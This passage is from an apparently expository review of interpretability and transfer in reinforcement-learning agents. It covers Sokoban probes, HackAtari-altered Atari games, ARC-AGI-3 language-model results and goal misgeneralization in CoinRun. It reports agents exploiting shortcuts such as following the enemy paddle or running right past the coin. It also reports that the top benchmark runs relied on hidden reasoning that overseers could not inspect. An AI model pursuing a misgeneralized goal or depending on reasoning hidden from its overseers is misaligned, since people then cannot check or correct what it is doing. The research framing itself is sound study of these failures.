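The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and look for understandable content in its internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* does this for agents that play Sokoban, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen concept from a network's activity. Here the concept is the direction in which the agent will push a box off a particular square. Researchers record the network's memory for that square, note what the agent later does there, and train the probe to predict that behavior from the memory.

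In a simplified example, the memory for a square might be two numbers, 0.2 and 1.0. A linear probe scores each direction by multiplying these numbers by learned weights and adding the results. If the weights are (2, 0) for "up" and (0, 2) for "left", the scores are 0.4 and 2.0, so the probe predicts the agent will push the box left.

A correct prediction shows that the memory contains the information, but the agent may not use it. In a Pong agent, a probe for the ball's height could succeed by picking up the height of the enemy's paddle. Researchers therefore also intervene on the memory. Adding (2, 0) in the example changes the memory to (2.2, 1.0) and the scores to 4.4 for "up" and 2.0 for "left". If the agent now pushes the box up, the decoded plan influences what it does.

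The Sokoban research includes such interventions in levels with a shortcut for the agent or for a box, as well as interventions that aim to make the agent behave optimally. The researchers also looked at whether the decoded concepts and planning-like behaviour emerge together during training, and extended the analysis to another type of network and to a small version of Pac-Man.

An intervention may put the agent's memory in a state unlike any that occurs in normal play. The agent's reaction would still show that the plan can affect its moves, but it would be less reliable evidence of how the agent normally chooses them.

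An overseer can check different things with each method:

| What the overseer wants to know | Tree that plays | Tree that imitates a network | Probes and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action in a given state | Exact answer | Probable answer | Only what the decoded plan covers |
| Whether the agent uses an unexpected cue | Visible if the tree's inputs have clear meanings | Visible only if the copy uses the same cue | Only if someone thinks of a probe for it |
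| Whether the agent is safe in every state | Provable for small trees if the equations of the environment are known | A proof covers only the copy | No proof |
| What the agent intends to do later | Requires simulating the game | Requires simulating the game | Can be decoded in advance |

The second row is the best argument for trees. Before the Pong discovery, researchers would hardly have thought to probe for the distance between the two paddles, and a probe for the ball would probably have reassured them. But a tree can only reveal cues that are among its inputs, and people chose the SCoBots' inputs.

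Probes have the advantage when no small tree performs well enough. In HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 5,023 points even when allowed up to 1,024 leaves, while the network earned 8,898. An overseer who wants the network's performance has to keep the network, and can examine it with probes or through an imperfect copy.

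## Whether the agents cope with changed tasks

Researchers could see the shortcut in Pong by reading the SCoBots' decision tree, but they had to alter the game to show that pixel agents relied on it too. Altered games can test any agent, whether or not people can read its policy. In most earlier transfer tests, the researchers who built the agent also chose the changes. Kansky and colleagues wrote their own Breakout variations for Schema Networks, and Zambaldi and colleagues lengthened the paths in a puzzle they had invented. A broader comparison requires testing many agents on the same set of changes to many games.

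### Making games easier

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games for this purpose. HackAtari overwrites some bytes in the console's memory while the game runs. For example, it holds a car still by writing the same position into the car's byte at every frame. The game's own program then draws the picture and detects collisions from the altered memory, so both pixel agents and object-based agents can play the altered games.

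In 2025, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to test a dozen types of agent on 17 games. Most of their changes make a game simpler or should make no difference to a competent player. For example, the enemies disappear from Seaquest, the cars in Freeway stop, or the player's boxer turns red. If an agent fails on a harder game, it may have relied on a shortcut or the game may be too hard, but added difficulty can't explain a failure on an easier game.

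The method has two weaknesses. Some of the changes do not obviously make the game easier, such as a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man or a restriction on when the plane in River Raid may fire. Removing enemies also removes the points for shooting them, so a score of 0 in the empty version of Seaquest means only that the submarine never completed a rescue. It may still have picked up divers, as the plain network in the NEXUS experiments did.

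### People and pixel agents

To check that the changes had not made the games harder, Blüml and colleagues had people play the original and altered versions of 15 games. They give the number of participants as both 128 and 134. For each person and version, they averaged the middle half of the scores, so that one lucky or careless game had little effect. People improved on most of the altered games. This is good evidence that most of the changes did not add difficulty, but the comparison with the agents is slightly unfair because the participants could keep learning from one game to the next, while the agents' weights were fixed.

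All the agents had trained only on the original games. These are the scores of two pixel agents before and after some of the changes. IMPALA, another neural method, learns from many copies of a game running in parallel.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
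| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Pong, enemy stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

The Pong result fits the earlier finding that agents follow the enemy's paddle, because a stationary paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. IMPALA coped much better with this change, although it also learned from pixels.

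These failures can be hard to predict from an agent's score in the normal game. In normal Freeway, PPO scored 31 and IMPALA scored 33. When stopped cars stood at the edge of the screen, PPO improved to 39 and IMPALA fell to 11. With the cars stopped elsewhere, PPO fell to 8 and IMPALA rose slightly.

Blüml and colleagues express each change relative to the original performance, after subtracting the score of random play:

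change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the agent's score and the random-play score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same two scores in the altered game. Random play in Pong scores about −21. If this holds for both versions, PPO's change is (6 − 39)/39, a loss of 85%, and IMPALA's is (27 − 30)/30, a loss of 10%.

IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel agents, yet by this measure it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. (The printed scores show only nine such losses, and the subtraction of random play may account for the tenth.)

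### Agents that receive objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents with object-based inputs. Some received a simplified picture, such as a "binary mask" showing every object as a white box on black. Another received a list of object types and positions, and the SCoBots received relational concepts such as distances. All of these agents used PPO, so the comparison tests objects and relations as inputs and gives no evidence about policies written as rules or trees.

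| Game and change | Pixels | Binary mask | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing, starting positions swapped | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Bowling, player shifted | 67 → 63 | 70 → 67 | 99 → 0 | 51 → 51 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
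| Amidar, enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 525 → 513 | 357 → 25 | 116 → 18 |

The colour changes had almost no effect on the object-based agents in the first two rows, which is unsurprising because their inputs either left out colour or did not depend on it. This is an advantage of the input, but it required no learning because someone had decided in advance that colour doesn't matter.

Object-based inputs helped much less when positions or gameplay changed. Swapping the two boxers' starting positions ruined the performance of the binary-mask and object-list agents, while pixel PPO kept more than half its score and IMPALA stayed at 94. An object list still contains coordinates, and a network can memorise "move right at the start" from those as easily as from pixels. The SCoBots did well, perhaps because the distance between the boxers depends less on where each one starts. However, their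 scores for Boxing and Bowling are identical, including the uncertainty intervals, in both the original games and one variant of each, so one set may be a copying error.

The drop in score with the pigs in Amidar may instead come from the object categories. An agent that learned about one type of enemy may receive a pig as a new type and ignore it. Pixel PPO scored higher with the pigs than before.

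Across the 15 games, the SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine games. Relational inputs therefore seem to have made the agents more stable than object lists alone did. However, although the agents shared an algorithm, the mask-based agents trained for only 40 million frames and pixel PPO for 200 million, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the input.

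### A small drop from a low score

A relative drop measures how much of its own performance an agent loses, so an agent that plays badly can still have a small one. In the altered Breakout, the SCoBots kept all of their 21 points, while IMPALA lost 75% but still scored 76. In a version of Amidar where a paint roller replaces the player's character, the SCoBots stayed at 116 while IMPALA fell by 83%, from 1,215 to 205. IMPALA therefore scored higher in both altered games despite its larger relative drops.

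Bank Heist has the opposite pattern. The SCoBots lost 85% of their score there, but their remaining 108 points beat IMPALA's 0.

IMPALA's average score across the altered games was still above human level, so a user who only wants points might prefer it to an agent with a smaller drop. A high average does not make IMPALA safe to use in every game, though, because it scored zero or less in five of the 15. The average includes a score of 240,218 in an altered version of Asterix, up from 3,543. Several weaker agents also gained in that version, so the change probably made points easier to collect.

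The absolute score depends on both transfer and how well the agent learned the original game, while the relative drop makes agents that learned it poorly look better at transfer. Comparing agents with the same score in the original game would avoid both problems. For example, researchers could save IMPALA's weights early in training, when it scored about 21 in Breakout, and test that version on the red paddle and ball.

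### The case against built-in structure

If objects in the input are not enough, one response is to add more structure, such as relations, rules and causal models. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued for the opposite in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook these programs. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He advised researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build methods that can discover such things.

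Relational agents are almost exactly what Sutton warned against. But his evidence is a handful of historical cases about which methods perform best after years of growth in computing power. It doesn't show which agent will transfer better today for a researcher with a fixed budget. Sutton also accepted that successful vision networks keep some structure, such as convolution, so the dispute is about how much structure to build in.

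Varied training is the natural alternative to built-in structure for transfer. An agent that trains on only one version of Boxing is under no pressure to ignore the colour of the gloves, as it would be if it trained on boxers of every colour.

In 2023, DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, AdA, in a simulated 3D world on a pool of billions of tasks, each with its own layout, goal and rules for how objects combine. For example, a goal might need an object that appears only when two others touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task, and its transformer network keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so it can try different pairs of objects in the first attempt and go straight to the right pair in the next. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it adapts only through this memory. On new, hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. Larger networks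 and larger task pools gave better results.

AdA had no logical rules in its policy, which supports Sutton's view. But the researchers wrote the generator for its training world in terms of objects, relations such as "near", and rules for combining things. Much of the human knowledge was therefore built into the training tasks instead of the agent.

The Karel experiments by Rajabpour and colleagues suggest the same conclusion on a much smaller scale, because a plain network given the right few inputs matched or beat the programs.

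### Language models in unfamiliar games

Language models are now the most successful general agents in games they have not seen before. The standard test is ARC-AGI-3, which Rodionov also used. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions. Chollet (2026) designed them to require only "Core Knowledge" (basic notions such as objects and counting), not language or facts about the world. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

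The score reflects how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The leading models improved very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Agent | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading AI systems | Below 1% | Launch of the benchmark |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | High reasoning effort |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Carries forward only its written notes |
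| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Also keeps its hidden reasoning |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider's own memory features |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scoring has changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original scoring compared agents with the second-best human player, which made some results depend on luck. The current scoring uses the median player who completed the level. This standard is easier, but that can't account for a rise from below 1% to 100%.

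Early models often failed because they misunderstood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". Like the symbolic agents with false causal rules, a model could be right about what one action did but wrong about how the game worked. The two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3.

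Memory strongly affected scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. The effect was even clearer with GPT-6 Astra, which scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort, when it had only its written notes. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, and at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

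#### Symbols that the model writes for itself

GPT-6 Astra's notes resemble the symbolic states and plans of hybrid agents. In one game, the model wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes list objects, coordinates and the rules of the game. When it could run code, the model wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and for moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it observed. A much smaller model can also work this way. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the June milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the full competition with 72.56%.

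These results support both sides of the dispute. The model was built without relational layers or game-specific predicates, as Sutton would have advised. But it uses explicit objects, rules and plans, so symbolic descriptions seem useful for unfamiliar games. Rodionov's experiments suggest that these descriptions needn't be programs.

The results are less encouraging for readability. The 62.7% run depended on notes that anyone can inspect, though the shorthand takes some effort to decode. The runs near 100% also depended on reasoning that ARC Prize could not see, so the notes contain only part of what the best agent learned about the game.

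The results also don't separate general learning from human knowledge. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including text about games and programming, and their makers may also have trained them for this kind of task. The Decoder names targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's gain, which Anthropic has not explained. ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed, deterministic rules and advance only when the player moves, so they don't test the fast reactions that Atari games require.

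### Varied levels and the wrong goal

An agent trained on many tasks can still learn a shortcut if the shortcut works in all of them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for each episode. The agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the layout of the levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right end.

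The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. Training on varied layouts had taught it to handle new ones, but nothing in training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

A similar error occurred in a game with keys and chests, where only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were more chests than keys, so collecting every key always made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

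Moving the coin in as little as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. A little variation in training can therefore be enough, but only someone who already suspects the shortcut would know what to vary. Similarly, someone had to know that colour was irrelevant in Boxing to leave it out of the object list. Both methods rely on human knowledge of what should and should not matter.

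An object list would not have solved the CoinRun problem. It would have contained both the coin and the wall at the end of the level, and a rule about either one would have earned the full reward in training. A readable rule, such as "move right if the wall is to the right", would at least have let someone spot the mistake before the coin was moved.

### Changed laws on a tape of 32 cells

AdA and the language models have memory and can experiment during play. Most reinforcement learning agents are much worse at coping with new laws. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tested this in a deliberately simple world where the rules of motion change but the goal and the actions don't.

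The world is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one cell, and then every cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible groups of three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The goal is to set every cell to 0 within 32 moves. The agent sees the cells and the time but not the rule.

Suppose the row contains a single 1 after the agent's flip. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0, so the agent succeeds at once. Rule 90 makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, so the single 1 becomes two 1s. Rule 255 turns every cell to 1, so no agent can succeed.

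In training, each episode used a rule from one set, and the test used 30 rules from outside that set. These are some of the success rates, averaged over 20 training runs for each learning agent:

| Agent | Training rules | New rules | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 4.8% | 66% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% | 60% |
| DreamerV3, learns a neural world model | 6.2% | 3.6% | 58% |
| Belief tracker with a list of rules | 27.3% | 20.2% | 74% |

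The belief tracker is the structured agent in this comparison. It starts with a list of possible rules, all equally likely, and lowers the probability of those that fail to predict what happens. In the example above, one observation would distinguish rule 0 from rule 90. The tracker chooses the move with the best combination of expected progress and expected information about the rule. On new rules, it was about four times as successful as the learning agents, partly because it was given the list of possible rules and they were not.

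The tracker's success rate fell the most in percentage points (7.2, compared with 2.6 for DQN), but it kept the largest share of its original rate. As with the SCoBots, the ranking depends on how one measures the drop.

The test is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it first appears. Pan selected the 30 new rules for diversity, but the selection happened to favour chaotic rules (22 of the 30), which produce irregular patterns and may simply be harder to control. If the tracker's list included the new rules, its own drop in performance would suggest that they are harder, since they would have been as familiar to it as the old ones. HackAtari's simplified games avoid this problem. DQN also had little chance of inferring the rule, because it receives one row at a time and has no memory of how the last row changed.

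A planner that knew the true rule and tried 512 random sequences of eight moves before each step succeeded only 18.7% of the time. The rate is low because the search was limited, the goal can't be reached under some rules, and the task is difficult. The learning agents' reported final distances from the goal don't show whether they made partial progress, because each distance equals one minus the success rate.

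### What broad training costs

A pixel PPO agent in the HackAtari study took about four to six hours to train on one game. AdA needed a simulator that could generate billions of tasks and enough computing power to train on them. Such a simulator is possible for games, but no one can give an agent a billion variations of a real hospital or chemical plant to learn from.

Most of a language model's training is done before it is given a new game, but running it on the game is expensive. The 99.9% run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 for a whole set of games, while human participants received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A small rule-based policy, once trained, costs almost nothing to run. But people also spend time choosing its predicates and correcting its rules, and researchers rarely report those hours.

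### A fair comparison

HackAtari has suitable games for comparing structure with varied training, but its agents differ in too many ways. A cleaner experiment would train four agents on each game:

| | Trained on the original game | Trained on many altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| Policy made of relational rules | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |

All four agents would receive the same object list, with the same detection errors. If people define predicates for the rules, the networks would receive the truth values of those predicates as inputs. If people also supply a strategy, such as "surface when oxygen is low", the networks would first learn to imitate a policy that follows it. Agents 2 and 4 would train on the same altered versions, since choosing these versions also takes human knowledge.

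Each agent would have the same total computing budget. For the rule-based agents, this would cover any neural teacher, language model or search for rules, as well as failed runs. The test games would contain types of change that no agent had trained on. If training varied colours and starting positions, for example, the test could remove the enemies. Researchers would report both the absolute scores and the drops from the original game, and compare agents that had reached the same score in that game.

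Comparing agents 2 and 4 would be the most informative. If agent 3 beats agent 1 but agents 2 and 4 do equally well, structure mainly substitutes for varied training, and the choice between them depends on the resources each requires. If agent 4 still beats agent 2, the form of the policy adds something that varied training does not. If agent 2 beats agent 4, the rules are limiting the agent, as Sutton would predict.

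A similar test for language models could have the same model choose each move directly in one version and write a program that chooses the moves in the other. Both versions would get the same observations, instructions and limit on reasoning. Rodionov's comparison came close, but the version that checked its program used far more resources than the others. The games would also have to be newer than the model and unlike anything in its training, which outsiders can rarely verify.
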